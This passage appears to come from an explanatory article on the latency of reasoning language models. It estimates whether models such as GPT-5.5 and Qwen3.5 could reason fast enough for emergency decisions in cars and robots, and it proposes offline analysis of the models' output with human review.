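The car in the pallet example has about one second. At this speed, GPT-5.5 would have time for only 16 more tokens after its reasoning, and the last three models would still be reasoning long after the car had reached the pallet. A planner that starts again ten times a second, like the one from Munich, would have ten tokens per round. Qwen3.5 would need hardware that generates more than 2,600 tokens a second to finish its usual reasoning in time.

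Madur also reports that all 3,000 requests took about an hour, an average of 1.2 seconds each if the program sent them one at a time. Some of the models wrote so much that the program probably sent several requests at once, in which case each took longer. These times include sending each request over the internet and writing a short justification, so a model built into a car could respond faster. Takemoto gave reasoning models half as many scenarios as the others because they took longer to answer.

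Language models don't always reason when asked to. At Huang's low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 5 used no reasoning tokens in 99 per cent of answers, and GPT-5.6-Luna used none in about 60 per cent. An engineer would have to measure the slowest answers as well as the average, because every decision has to meet the deadline.

Other decisions allow more time. The robot that hesitated had nearly five seconds to act. At 100 tokens a second, that is enough for about 480 tokens, more than Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.5 used on average. The transplant surgeon could wait even for Qwen3.5, which would take half a minute. But the robot would also need a description of the scene in a form the model can process, and the scene would keep changing while the model reasoned.

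A language model could contribute to a car's decisions without having to meet the car's time limit. Engineers could ask it to look for missing considerations in a thousand simulated emergencies, let it reason for as long as it needs, and have people review the results before changing the car's rules. The reasoning would take a little over seven hours at 26 seconds per case, and human review would take about 167 hours at ten minutes per case.
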